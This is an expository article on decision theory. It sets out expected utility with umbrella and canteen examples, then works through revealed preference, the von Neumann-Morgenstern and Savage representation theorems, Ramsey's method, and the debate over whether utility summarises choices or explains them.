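# Utility functions assigned to possible worlds and utility functions inferred from choices

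## Preferences, outcomes and the two directions of explanation

Decision theory is the study of how agents, such as people, committees or computer programs, choose and should choose between options whose results are uncertain. Its best-known rule is to maximise expected utility. An agent following this rule gives each possible result of an option a number, called its utility, multiplies that number by the probability of the result, adds up the products, and chooses the option with the largest sum. The rule has critics, and people who accept it disagree about where the utilities come from. Some hold that an agent has utilities before it chooses, much as it has beliefs, and chooses as it does partly because of them. Others hold that an observer works them out from the agent's choices, and that they are just a compact record of those choices.

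Decision theorists today mostly use "utility" for a measure of preference, and a preference can be for anything, including a stranger's welfare. Jeremy Bentham and later classical utilitarians used the word for pleasure or happiness. Utility also differs from money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* retells an example from Daniel Bernoulli (1738), in which a rich man can reasonably pay 9,000 ducats for a ticket with an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing, while a pauper cannot. The sums and chances are the same for both men, so the prizes must be worth different amounts to them.

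### The parts of a decision

The standard way to divide a decision into states, outcomes and acts comes from the statistician Leonard Savage's *Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954). A state is a way the world might be that the agent does not control and may be uncertain about. An outcome describes how things turn out in enough detail to settle what the agent cares about. Savage calls this a "consequence" and lets it cover anything that could concern a person, from money to the will of God. An act is a function that assigns one outcome to each state. In Savage's example, a cook has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth, possibly rotten, in hand. Breaking the sixth into the bowl is the act that yields a six-egg omelette if the egg is good, and no omelette and five wasted eggs if it is rotten.

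Johanna Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, reports a test from the philosopher James Joyce for whether an outcome is described in enough detail. The description is incomplete if the agent would strictly prefer the outcome with some further circumstance present to the same outcome without it. Applied strictly, the test makes decision tables enormous, so Richard Bradley (2014), in *Decision Theory*, asks only for features that affect the choice and that the agent can judge. For example, someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs the probability of rain but can ignore the probability of a dust storm on Mars.

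A lottery, unlike an act, specifies a probability for each of its outcomes. For example, leaving an umbrella at home is an act that results in a soaking if it rains and dry clothes if it doesn't. If the probability of rain is 0.6, the act corresponds to a lottery with a 0.6 chance of a soaking and a 0.4 chance of dry clothes.

### From utilities to a choice

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's umbrella example, the walker thinks the probability of rain is 0.6, would most like to stay dry with free hands, and would least like to get wet.

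| | Rain (probability 0.6) | No rain (probability 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | Dry, with a useful umbrella: 5 | Dry, with a useless umbrella: 5 |
| Leave the umbrella | Wet: 0 | Dry, hands free: 10 |

The encyclopedia treats the two results of taking the umbrella as a single outcome. Listing them separately gives four outcomes, which would matter if the walker felt foolish carrying an umbrella under a clear sky. The walker does not, so both results get a utility of 5.

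The expected utility of an act A is

EU(A) = Σ P(s) × u(A(s)),

where the sum runs over the states s, P(s) is the probability of a state, A(s) is the outcome of the act in that state, and u is the utility function. In this form the formula assumes that the act has no bearing on how probable the states are, which is safe enough for umbrellas and weather. Taking the umbrella scores 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5. Leaving it scores 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. The walker should take it.

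Suppose the utilities are instead 4 for carrying the umbrella, 2 for getting wet and 8 for free hands, with the same probabilities. The outcomes are ranked as before, but taking the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker should leave it. An ordinal utility function, in which only the order of the numbers matters, is therefore not enough for decisions under uncertainty. Expected utility needs a cardinal function, in which the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities also matter.

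In the umbrella case, the choice depends on the probability of rain, p, and on a fraction, c, which is the utility gap between "wet" and "carrying the umbrella" divided by the gap between "wet" and "hands free". With the original numbers c is 5/10, or one half, and with the altered numbers it is (4 − 2)/(8 − 2), or one third. If "wet" counts as 0 and "hands free" as 1, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of c and leaving it has an expected utility of 1 − p, so the walker should take the umbrella whenever c is greater than 1 − p. Here 1 − p is 0.4, so the walker should take the umbrella with the original numbers and leave it with the altered ones. Multiplying all the utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to them all, doesn't change c or the choice, so the zero and unit of a cardinal scale are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit.

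### From a choice to utilities

Suppose instead that an observer sees the walker leave the house with an umbrella but knows nothing about the walker's beliefs or tastes. If the walker maximises expected utility and is not indifferent, c must be greater than 1 − p. This inequality has two unknowns, so very different people can satisfy it. A walker who finds an umbrella nearly as bad as a soaking (c = 0.2) but is almost certain of rain (p = 0.9) will take one, and so will a walker who hardly minds the umbrella (c = 0.9) and thinks rain unlikely (p = 0.2). If the two umbrella outcomes may also differ in utility, there are three unknowns.

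More choices narrow the range of utility functions that fit. Lara Buchak, in *Decision Theory*, imagines someone who generally takes an umbrella when the reported chance of rain is at least 50%. If this person trusts the forecast, we can infer that they find carrying an umbrella only moderately burdensome compared with getting wet, and the inequality gives c = 1/2 for a switch at p = 0.5. But if they think forecasters exaggerate, and so halve every reported figure, they actually switch at p = 0.25, and c is 3/4.

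An observer who wants to avoid such assumptions can separate belief from taste by offering further choices. Buchak traces the method to the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who in 1926 wanted to measure degrees of belief by what people would do. The observer first offers the walker a prize that is equally welcome in any weather, and asks whether the walker would rather win it if it rains or by drawing a winning ticket from a set of ten. If the walker is indifferent when six tickets win, p is 0.6. The observer then offers a choice between carrying the umbrella for certain and a lottery between "hands free" and "wet". If the walker is indifferent when the chance of "hands free" is one half, c is one half. The observer now has every number assumed in the first calculation, except the arbitrary zero and unit.

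Nobody faces choices like these when leaving the house, and the method works only if the walker's answers are consistent with each other. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved which conditions on preferences guarantee this consistency for lotteries, and Savage did the same for acts.

### Does utility explain choice or summarise it?

The same inequality is used in both directions, so the arithmetic can't be used to decide which direction is right. Franz Dietrich and Christian List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, give the example of Franz, who leaves his office for a café because he wants coffee and believes that the café has some and the office has none. Decision theory replaces the want with a utility function and the belief with a probability function. Those functions either stand for real states of Franz's mind or redescribe a pattern in his behaviour. Dietrich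 and List defend the first view, which they call mentalism, against the second, behaviourism.

Samir Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, says that philosophers typically take utilities to be psychologically real, while economists typically take them to represent preferences. There is a similar disagreement about preference itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers and decision theorists regard a preference as a judgement that explains a person's disposition to choose, whereas "revealed preference" theory, popular among economists, equates the preference with the disposition. Savage wanted preference to depend, at least in principle, on decisions between acts and objected to settling it by introspection. Some philosophers also disagree with the majority view in their field. Thoma (2021), for example,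 argues in *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory* that even people who want explanations in terms of beliefs and desires should interpret preference behaviourally.

On the summary view, utilities can still be used for prediction. An observer who has fitted c to a year of past mornings can use it to predict tomorrow's choice, whether or not c corresponds to anything in the walker's head. But if the observer sets c above 1 − p only because the walker took the umbrella today, the value of c does not explain why the walker took it. The two views differ more clearly over mistakes. Suppose Buchak's umbrella-carrier one day leaves the umbrella at home although rain seems almost certain. If utilities are attitudes, it makes sense to say that this person was careless and acted against them. If a preference is nothing more than what the person chose, the choice cannot have gone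 against a preference, and Thoma gives this as one of the reasons why philosophers usually reject the pure form of that view.

Buchak separates the question of whether preferences define utility or merely provide evidence of it from the question of whether utility is psychologically real. Functionalists take an intermediate position, holding that utility is real and that its role in producing preferences is at least part of what makes it what it is. A theorist can therefore define utility in terms of preferences and still hold that it is psychologically real.

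### Observations and policies

So far the walker has chosen once, with no news coming in. Suppose a forecast will arrive before the walk. The walker's prior, meaning the probabilities held before any observation, now has to cover the forecast as well as the weather:

| | Forecast of rain | Forecast of dry weather |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| No rain | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Conditioning on an observation means discarding the possibilities it rules out and scaling up the probabilities of the rest until they sum to one. A forecast of rain rules out the right-hand column, so the probability of rain becomes 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83. After a forecast of dry weather, it becomes 0.1/0.4, or 0.25. With the original utilities, the walker who conditions and then compares acts will take the umbrella if the forecast is rain (5 against about 1.7) and leave it if the forecast is dry (7.5 against 5).

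The walker could also choose a policy in advance, which is a rule that specifies an act for each possible observation. There are four policies here. Under the prior, following the forecast has an expected utility of 0.6 × 5 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.3 × 10 = 6. Always taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, never taking it 4, and doing the opposite of what the forecast suggests 3. The best policy prescribes the same acts the walker would choose by waiting for the forecast and conditioning on it.

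Savage recommends treating the choice of a whole plan as a single decision. His cook would choose something like "break it into the bowl, and in case of disaster have toast", rather than choosing "break it into the bowl" and thinking about breakfast later. Savage names this principle after the proverb "Look before you leap". He admits that planning an entire life this way is far beyond anyone's ability, but he still thinks the theory should be about such a plan, with small, manageable problems used in its place.

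For umbrellas it makes no difference which method the walker uses, but it can when the results of an act in one situation depend on what the agent would have done in another. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* gives the example of Alice, who threatens to hunt Bob down if he steals from her. Once Bob has stolen something small, retaliating would do Alice more harm than good, so the best act given her beliefs after the theft is to let it go. But if Bob can foresee how Alice would respond, a policy of retaliating may prevent the theft, and a score calculated from the prior includes that benefit. An agent is updateless if it keeps choosing by its prior and never discards the possibilities that an observation rules out.

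### Three questions about a utility function

Disputes about utility often conflate three questions: what utility is a function of, where its values come from, and whether agents should use it to score single acts or whole policies. The answers can vary independently. Savage applies utility to outcomes, derives its values from preferences between acts, and counts a whole plan as one act. Someone could keep his outcomes and plans but take the values to be strengths of desire, or keep the derivation from preferences but let the agent decide again after each observation. An argument for scoring policies therefore doesn't establish where utilities come from, although writers sometimes move from one question to the other without saying so.

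If utility summarises choice, it is a function of outcomes, and its values are whatever numbers fit the agent's preferences between lotteries or acts. If utility is an attitude, it may have the same domain, but its values are facts about what the agent wants, and choices are evidence for them. Neither view by itself settles whether to score acts or policies. In updateless decision theory, which begins with Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), utility is a function of everything that happens in a possible universe, which Dai describes as the running of a program. The problem specifies the agent's preferences over those universes, and the agent chooses using its prior probabilities. In Vladimir Nesov's ambient decision theory, a variant of Dai's, the agent starts with a fixed definition of utility and a separate definition of its own action, and tries to prove how the value of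 utility depends on the action. The agent therefore has to work out this dependence before there is any choice for an observer to record.

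## Utility as a summary of choices

Early theorists of consumer choice treated utility as a psychological quantity that explained what people bought. Their successors dropped one assumption after another, including that utility could be measured on a cardinal scale. Little remained except indifference curves, which join bundles of goods that a consumer likes equally. In 1938 Paul Samuelson argued in *Economica* that they had stopped too early. He pointed out that economists no longer claimed to know by introspection how utility behaves, and that many would doubt they knew the slopes of indifference curves any better. He found "vestigial traces of the utility concept" in even the most modern theory, and proposed starting instead from what consumers buy.

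Joshua Cohen (1995), in *Samuelson's operationalist-descriptivist thesis*, describes this as an operational redefinition of utility, which defines utility by the procedure for observing it. Samuelson soon went back to ordinal utility functions, but others took the idea further. In its pure form, the view is that there is nothing behind an agent's choices for a utility function to measure.

### Choices from menus

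An option is revealed preferred to another if the agent chooses it from a menu that contains both. Under Samuelson's weak axiom of revealed preference, if x is revealed preferred to y, then y is never revealed preferred to x. This version assumes that the agent picks exactly one option from each menu and never picks arbitrarily to break a tie.

Suppose three customers use a canteen that serves tea, coffee and juice, though not always all of them on the same day.

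| Menu | Ann | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea, coffee, juice | Tea | Coffee | (never offered) |
| Tea, coffee | Tea | Tea | Tea |
| Coffee, juice | Coffee | Coffee | Coffee |
| Tea, juice | Tea | Tea | Juice |

Ann's choices satisfy the axiom. If we give tea a utility of 3, coffee 2 and juice 1, we can recover all four of her choices from the rule "take the drink with the highest number". Any other numbers in the same order would work equally well.

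Ben's choices violate the axiom because he takes coffee when tea is available, and then takes tea when coffee is available. No utility function fits these choices, since it would have to give coffee a number both higher and lower than tea's. Ben may still have a good reason. Perhaps he sees juice on the menu as a sign that the canteen has had a delivery and the coffee is fresh. To fit a utility function to his choices, an observer would then have to count fresh and stale coffee as different options.

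Cleo chooses tea over coffee, coffee over juice, and juice over tea. She never reverses a choice between two drinks, so her record satisfies the weak axiom, but no utility function fits it because tea would have to score higher than itself. If the canteen offered her all three drinks, she would violate the weak axiom whatever she picked, but an observer may never see that menu. In 1950 the economist Hendrik Houthakker introduced the strong axiom of revealed preference, which rules out such cycles, whatever their length.

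Real data usually come from shops, where the menu is everything the shopper can afford. Suppose apples cost £1 and loaves £2, and a shopper spends £10 on two apples and four loaves. The next week apples cost £2 and loaves £1, and the shopper spends £10 on four apples and two loaves. In each week the other week's basket would have cost only £8, so the shopper could have bought it with a little more of both goods and still spent less than £10. If more is always better, the first week's purchase implies that the basket with more loaves has the higher utility, and the second week's implies that the basket with more apples does.

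Sydney Afriat's 1967 theorem extends this reasoning to any finite list of prices and purchases. In the version given in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024), a continuous and increasing utility function fits the data if and only if the data contain no revealed preference cycle with a strict step. A step is strict when the rejected basket was cheaper than the chosen one. Echenique (2019), in *New developments in revealed preference theory*, credits work of this kind with "giving empirical meaning to the hypothesis of rationality" in economics. If the shopper's tastes stayed the same from one week to the next, two receipts can be enough to refute the hypothesis, without any questions about what the shopper felt.

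A shopper can pass the test without revealing how the two baskets compare. If the shopper had bought the apple-heavy basket when apples were cheap and the loaf-heavy one when loaves were cheap, each purchase would have cost £8 and the alternative £10. A shopper with only £8 to spend could not have afforded the alternative either time.

### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

Ann's menus determine the order of her utilities but not the sizes of the gaps between them. Von Neumann and Morgenstern (1944) obtained the gaps by adding lotteries to the menu. They assumed that the agent ranks all lotteries over a given set of outcomes, including lotteries whose prizes are other lotteries, and that the ranking satisfies four axioms:

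- Completeness. Given any two lotteries, the agent finds at least one of them at least as good as the other. If each is at least as good as the other, the agent is indifferent.
- Transitivity. If L is at least as good as M, and M is at least as good as N, then L is at least as good as N.
- Continuity. If B ranks between A and C, there is some probability p at which the agent is indifferent between B and a lottery that gives C with probability p and A otherwise.
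- Independence. L is at least as good as M if and only if a lottery giving L with probability p and N otherwise is at least as good as one giving M with probability p and N otherwise. This holds for every N and for every p above zero.

The theorem also requires reduction, the assumption that the agent treats a lottery over lotteries as equivalent to the simple lottery with the same overall chances.

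Continuity seems wrong to some people because it implies that a person would accept a small enough risk of death for $10. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped. Independence is the axiom that people most famously violate, although it sounds harmless in the abstract, since the two mixtures differ only in whether they contain L or M.

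Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy these conditions if and only if some function u assigns a number to each outcome so that the agent finds L at least as good as M exactly when the expected value of u is at least as high for L as for M. The function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit.

### Finding the numbers

An observer can find Ann's utilities with the standard gamble, the question used to measure the umbrella walker's c. She likes juice least and tea most, so the observer sets u(juice) = 0 and u(tea) = 1. To find u(coffee), the observer offers her a choice between coffee for certain and a gamble that gives tea with probability p and juice otherwise. Suppose Ann takes the gamble when p is 0.9 and the coffee when p is 0.5. The observer tries values in between until Ann is indifferent, say at p = 0.75. The gamble's expected utility is then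 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.75, so u(coffee) must also be 0.75.

Completeness guarantees that Ann has an answer to every question. Continuity guarantees that she is indifferent at some probability. Independence implies that she always prefers a higher chance of tea to a lower one, so there is only one such probability.

So far the observer has only assigned numbers. The claim that Ann maximises expected utility has content because it also applies to choices the observer has not yet used. Suppose the canteen adds water, and the same procedure gives it a utility of 0.4. Ann's choice between water for certain and a lottery with an even chance of coffee or juice would then test the claim.

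Ann is indifferent between coffee and a 0.75 chance of tea with juice otherwise, so by independence she is also indifferent to replacing the coffee in the lottery with that gamble. By reduction, the result is equivalent to a 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 chance of tea, with juice otherwise. Water is equivalent to a 0.4 chance of tea, and Ann prefers the higher chance, so she should take the water. The lottery's expected utility is also 0.375, since 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.375. The proof of the theorem uses the same replacement to reduce any lottery over the four drinks to a single chance of tea rather than juice, and that chance is the lottery's expected utility. If Ann chooses the lottery over the water, her preferences violate at least one of the axioms, or her tastes have changed since the observer measured them.

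The observer could have started with different numbers for juice and tea. With juice at 1 and tea at 5, coffee would have to be at 4, because it must still lie three quarters of the way up. In general, if v is another function whose expected value ranks Ann's lotteries correctly, her indifference requires that

v(coffee) = 0.75 × v(tea) + 0.25 × v(juice),

and there is a similar equation for every other outcome. Once we choose v(tea) and v(juice), these equations settle everything else. Every such v therefore has the form v = a × u + b, where a is a positive number. Squaring the utilities would keep the drinks in order but would lower coffee to 0.5625, and so would wrongly imply that Ann is indifferent at p = 0.5625.

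So there is no fact about whether an outcome has positive or negative utility, and an observer cannot compare Ann's utilities with another person's. In the encyclopedia's example, two people have exactly the same preferences over holidays, but one person's holidays range from a living hell to a dream come true, and the other's from bad to quite bad. Someone who thinks that utility measures an attitude would say the numbers omit a difference between the two people. On the summary view, the numbers are complete because the two people would choose alike.

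Some people's choices fit no utility function for money. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives a version of an example by the economist Maurice Allais, in which someone draws a ball from an urn of 80 red balls, 19 green and 1 blue.

| Lottery | Red (0.80) | Green (0.19) | Blue (0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £0 | £1,000 | £1,000 |
| B | £0 | £1,200 | £0 |
| C | £1,000 | £1,000 | £1,000 |
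| D | £1,000 | £1,200 | £0 |

Many people prefer B to A but C to D. C gives them £1,000 for certain, whereas they will probably win nothing with either A or B and may as well try for the larger prize. If they maximised expected utility, their preference for C over D would mean that

0.20 × u(£1,000) > 0.19 × u(£1,200) + 0.01 × u(£0),

and their preference for B over A would mean the reverse. The two choices differ only in what the red balls pay, which independence says should make no difference. Theorists disagree about whether such people are irrational or whether the table leaves out something they care about, such as the frustration of drawing the blue ball after turning down a certain £1,000. Unless we redescribe the outcomes, though, expected utility is simply an inaccurate summary of what these people choose.

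### Getting probabilities from choices as well

The standard gamble, like the ten-ticket question about rain, needs probabilities that the observer and the agent agree on. Outside casinos, agents mostly have to rely on their own beliefs. Ramsey also showed how to infer those beliefs and the agent's utilities together from choices alone.

Ramsey's method begins with a proposition that Ann doesn't care about in itself, such as that the next bus will have an odd number. She prefers tea to juice. If she is indifferent between "tea if odd, juice if even" and "juice if odd, tea if even", she must consider odd and even equally probable, so the observer has an event of probability one half without having assumed any probabilities. If tea has a utility of 1 and juice has a utility of 0, a drink she likes exactly as much as "tea if odd, juice if even" has a utility of 0.5. A drink halfway between that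 one and tea has a utility of 0.75, and further halving fills in the scale.

With the utilities in place, the observer can measure any other belief. Suppose coffee is at 0.75 and Ann is indifferent between coffee for certain and an act that gives her tea if it rains and juice if it doesn't. Her probability of rain is then

P(rain) = (u(coffee) − u(juice)) / (u(tea) − u(juice)) = 0.75.

The calculation is valid only if rain does not change how much she likes tea or juice. Ramsey did not give a full proof, which may be why Savage's version, published nearly three decades later, became much more influential.

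Savage works in the opposite order and finds the probabilities first. He assumes that the agent ranks every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including those that nobody could carry out. He then defines belief by preferences between bets, so Ann considers rain at least as probable as snow if she finds "tea if it rains, otherwise juice" at least as good as "tea if it snows, otherwise juice".

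The definition gives sensible results only if Ann's preferences have a certain structure, which Savage sets out in six postulates. Besides completeness and transitivity, the best known is the sure-thing principle. It says that when two acts have the same outcome in some states, the agent should ignore those states in comparing them. Suppose Ann has a preference between f and g in this table:

| Act | Rain | No rain |
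|---|---|---|
| f | Tea | Cake |
| g | Coffee | Cake |
| f′ | Tea | Nothing |
| g′ | Coffee | Nothing |

If she prefers f to g, the reason must be what happens in the rain, since both acts give her cake otherwise. She should therefore also prefer f′ to g′. The principle plays the same role for acts as independence does for lotteries, and the usual Allais preferences violate both. Theorists dispute whether independence should hold for updateless agents.

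The other four postulates are easier to state in words:

- If Ann prefers tea to juice, she also prefers tea to juice given rain, given snow, or given any other event that she doesn't regard as certain not to happen.
- If she would rather bet on rain than on snow when the prize is tea, she would also rather bet on rain when the prize is cake.
- She is not indifferent between all acts.
- If she prefers one act to another, she can divide the states into finitely many events, each so improbable that changing what either act yields in just one of them, even to something terrible, would not alter her preference.

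The last postulate turns comparisons of belief into numbers. Suppose someone will draw one of 1,000 tickets, and Ann has no preference about which ticket to bet on. If she would rather bet on rain than on a set of 599 tickets, but would rather bet on a set of 601 tickets than on rain, her probability of rain is between 0.599 and 0.601. Drawing from more tickets narrows the range, and in the limit only one number remains. Every act then corresponds to a lottery with known probabilities, and the observer can find Ann's utilities much as before. Savage proved that anyone who satisfies the postulates has exactly one probability function and a utility function that is unique except for its zero and unit.

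Savage's definition of belief doesn't work for everyone. Someone indifferent between all outcomes would be indifferent between all bets, but might well think rain more likely than snow. Savage's theorem doesn't cover such a person, because its postulates require some strict preference. Yet such a person seems possible, which suggests that betting is a way to measure belief rather than what belief is.

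### The case for the view

Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Case for Mindless Economics*, defended revealed preference against neuroeconomics, the use of brain research to study economic decisions. They argued that economists rely on revealed preference because economic data come in the form of choices. For example, they argued that brain science can neither confirm nor refute an economic model in which a drug addict's choices satisfy the strong axiom, because it doesn't address whether they do. Dietrich and List, who defend the opposite view, call this version of behaviourism particularly radical. Gul and Pesendorfer do accept that psychology can be a source of ideas for economic models, as the blog Noahpinion points out in *"The Case For Mindless Economics", 10 years on* (2015).

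A post on Econlib (2006) agreed that results in one field can't contradict results about something else entirely, but complained that Gul and Pesendorfer came close to making economics separate from other fields by definition. The complaint seems fair. If brain scans or questionnaires predicted future purchases better than past purchases do, economists who care only about choices would have good reason to use them, even though a scan can't show that a consistent set of purchases was inconsistent.

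Johanna Thoma makes a more moderate case in *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory*, where the best motive for revealed preference theory is that it leaves the causes of choice unspecified, rather than a general suspicion of the mind. People choose out of habit, impulse or obligation, or after long deliberation, and psychologists disagree about the details. Researchers have also applied decision theory successfully to rats, pigeons and monkeys, whose psychology presumably differs from ours. The same model can cover every consistent chooser if preferences are patterns of choice, but only agents that judge what is better if preferences are such judgements.

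Thoma also argues that the outcomes in decision theory are too finely described to be what people want. Someone may want coffee, but a decision model may have to include a preference for coffee in the morning, on a day when the drinker isn't running late and there is enough left for a flatmate. It is hard to believe that people have a separate attitude to each such combination, even when they act for good reasons. Thoma therefore recommends treating the detailed preferences as descriptions of choice and using them to work out the simpler desires behind it. Her argument shows at most that the numbers in a decision model don't directly represent what is behind choice, not that there is nothing behind it.

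Some critics object that people sometimes choose on the basis of false beliefs, so an observer can't describe a choice without saying what the agent believes. Thoma (2021), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts that the options must be described as the agent sees them, but denies that this makes preference itself a mental state. Another objection is that a preference can't explain a choice if it is just the choice itself. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that we can explain facts by bringing many of them under one pattern, without naming a cause. Ann's four utilities bring infinitely many possible choices between lotteries under one pattern, unlike a number fitted to a single choice.

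Because an agent faced with a menu has to choose something, the view also guarantees complete preferences. This is a limited advantage, because those preferences may not be transitive. Suppose someone can't decide between a job in Oslo and a job in Lima, and would toss a coin. They would still toss a coin if the Oslo salary went up by £10, although they would certainly take the better-paid Oslo job over the original one. If we record each coin toss as indifference, Lima has the same utility as both Oslo jobs, yet the two Oslo jobs differ in utility, which violates transitivity.

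### Maximising as consistency

The theorems also offer a reason to maximise expected utility. Under Daniel Bernoulli's rule, everyone maximises the same function, the logarithm of wealth. Letting each person use their own utilities is a natural improvement, but Buchak notes that people may not be able to find out their precise utilities by introspection. The theorems make this unnecessary, because a person's preferences satisfy the axioms exactly when there is some utility function whose expectation they maximise. On the summary view, there are no independent utilities, so the instruction to maximise expected utility can only mean that a person's preferences should be consistent in this way.

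The usual argument for being consistent is that inconsistent agents can give things up and get nothing in return. Cleo prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea. If she has a juice, she should be willing to pay a penny to swap it for coffee, another to swap the coffee for tea, and a third to swap the tea for juice. She would then have what she started with and be three pence poorer.

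Schwarz points out that this argument, known as a money pump, fails if Cleo can foresee the offers. She would realise that taking the tea leads back to juice at a total cost of three pence, so she would stop at coffee. But a different sequence of offers makes her pay unnecessarily even if she foresees it. She can buy tea for a penny immediately, or wait. If she waits, she can have a free coffee, or wait again. If she waits again, she can have either tea or juice for free. Cleo knows that she would choose juice at the end, so at the middle stage she would take the coffee. At the start she is therefore choosing between free coffee and tea for a penny. Assuming her preference for tea is strong enough, she pays the penny, although she could have had the tea for free by waiting twice.

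According to Schwarz, similar arguments apply to almost all violations of the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. But these arguments depend on assumptions about how agents plan. For example, Cleo would keep her penny if she could decide at the start to wait for the free tea and stick to that decision, even though she would prefer juice when the time came.

Consistency is also a weak requirement. Imagine a man who hates getting wet but always chooses whatever makes a soaking most likely. His preferences may satisfy every axiom, and by the theorem a soaking would then have the highest utility for him. On the summary view, he is making no mistake. Defenders of that view can't point to other choices that reveal his hatred of getting wet, because the example assumes there are none.

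### What the theorems prove

A representation theorem proves that if an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, an observer can describe the agent as maximising expected utility. The theorem doesn't prove that anyone's preferences satisfy the axioms, and the Allais choices suggest that many people's don't.

The theorem also assumes a ranking of infinitely many lotteries or acts, but an observer will see only a few choices. Someone who says that utility summarises choice must therefore include choices that the agent would make if offered the options but will never face. Thoma's definition of the behavioural view allows for this, since it counts what an agent hypothetically would choose. But we then need a reason to think there are facts about those hypothetical choices, and the most obvious one is that the agent is in some lasting condition that would produce them.

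The theorem doesn't imply that the agent calculates. Suppose an engineer builds a drinks machine that stores a long list of pairs of lotteries, with the one to dispense marked in each pair. If the list agrees with Ann's preferences, the machine's choices fit her utility function, even though it stores no number for coffee and never multiplies anything by a probability. But the theorem isn't evidence against calculation either. Suppose an agent has strengths of desire before it chooses anything, multiplies them by its degrees of belief and takes the option with the largest total. It would also satisfy the axioms, and an observer using the standard gamble would recover the numbers it had used, apart from their zero and unit.

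## Utility as an attitude that explains choices

If an agent has strengths of desire before it chooses anything, its utilities measure those strengths. Its choices are then evidence of its utilities, as a thermometer reading is evidence of temperature. This evidence can mislead, and there may be other kinds, such as what the agent reports about itself.

On this view, the instruction to maximise expected utility requires more than consistency. Buchak distinguishes two readings of it. On the wide reading, some utility function must fit your preferences. On the narrow reading, you must maximise the expectation of the utility function you actually have. The man who hates getting wet but always chooses to get soaked can satisfy the wide reading, but he violates the narrow one, because the function that fits his choices isn't his. A theorist who takes utilities to be attitudes can therefore say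 that the man is making a mistake.

### Romeo and the need for beliefs

Daniel Hausman, in *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012), uses Shakespeare's Romeo to argue that choices reveal preferences only to someone who knows what the chooser believes. Romeo finds Juliet in a tomb, apparently dead, and poisons himself, but she is only drugged and about to wake. An observer who knows this may conclude that Romeo preferred death to life with Juliet. But Romeo thought he was choosing between death and life without her.

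The umbrella inequality has the same form. Suppose Romeo assigns a utility of 1 to life with Juliet, 0 to life without her, and d to death. If he thinks she is dead with probability q, staying alive has an expected utility of 1 − q, so taking the poison implies only that d is greater than 1 − q. An observer who sets q to 0 because Juliet is in fact alive will infer that d is greater than 1, and so that Romeo prefers death to life with her. If q is 0.99, d only has to be greater than 0.01.

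In *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, Hausman (2000) had already recommended that economists abandon the notion of revealed preference. He thinks its defenders are right to want testable theories but wrong to conclude that economists must avoid mentioning subjective states. His main illustration is game theory. In *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, Beck (2024) gives the example of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. From best to worst, each player ranks the outcomes as defecting while the other cooperates, mutual cooperation, mutual defection, and cooperating while the other defects. This ranking explains why both defect, since defecting is better for each whatever the other does. But each player chooses only between two actions, never between the four outcomes, so the ranking that explains their choices is not a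 record of those choices.

Thoma recommends describing the options as the agent sees them. On that description, Romeo chose death over life without Juliet, and his preference may consist in nothing more than that choice. According to Beck, Thoma proposes that an observer include a feature in the description of an option whenever believing the option has that feature would change what the agent chooses. Beck objects that a feature changes the choice only if the agent cares about it, so the observer is still using information about motives.

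This objection may not hold, because an observer could find out which features matter to the agent by changing the agent's beliefs and seeing whether the choice changes. Romeo would presumably have put down the poison if he had seen Juliet breathe. But the observer still needs to know what Romeo believes. Ramsey and Savage showed how to infer beliefs and utilities together, but their method requires many further choices, which Romeo cannot make because the poison kills him.

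Berneman (2016) argues in *A Critique of Hausman's Interpretation of Revealed Preference Theory* that we cannot infer an agent's preferences from their choices even if we know their beliefs, because belief and preference together are not enough to produce a choice. Habit may be another factor. For example, someone who prefers coffee and can see that there is some may still choose tea out of habit.

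### The argument from scientific practice

Romeo's case shows that choices are incomplete evidence of preferences, but not that preferences are anything real. Dietrich and List argue for their reality from the way other sciences treat things they can't observe. Their argument has three premises:

- The best economic theories of decision-making all contain something that plays the role of preferences or beliefs, such as a utility function or a probability function.
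- A normal science provisionally accepts as real whatever its best theories are committed to, unless there are independent reasons to doubt those theories.
- Economics is a normal science.

Economists should therefore provisionally accept preferences and beliefs as real. In Dietrich and List's sense, a theory is committed to something if that thing is present in every admissible interpretation of the theory. Physicists accept electrons on this basis, although they see only the trail an electron leaves in a cloud chamber.

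Dietrich and List argue that economists could treat choices as evidence of attitudes even if choices were their only data. A behaviourist might object that economists have only choices to go on, but Dietrich and List answer that this confuses the evidence for a theory with its content. Archaeologists dig up pots and pans, but their theories are about how people lived. Dietrich and List also see no reason for economists to restrict themselves to choice data, since other sciences have repeatedly found ways to observe things that were once unobservable.

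Dietrich and List illustrate the practical difference with an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A dinner guest takes the medium apple from a bowl containing a large, a medium and a small one. When there is no large apple, the guest takes the small one. No ranking of the three apples fits both choices. The guest may care about how an apple compares with the others on offer, or may want the biggest apple but follow a rule against taking it. If these hypotheses imply the same choices, a behaviourist has to treat them as equivalent. They think there is a fact about which hypothesis is correct, and that the guest's own account, or behaviour in new situations, could help establish it.

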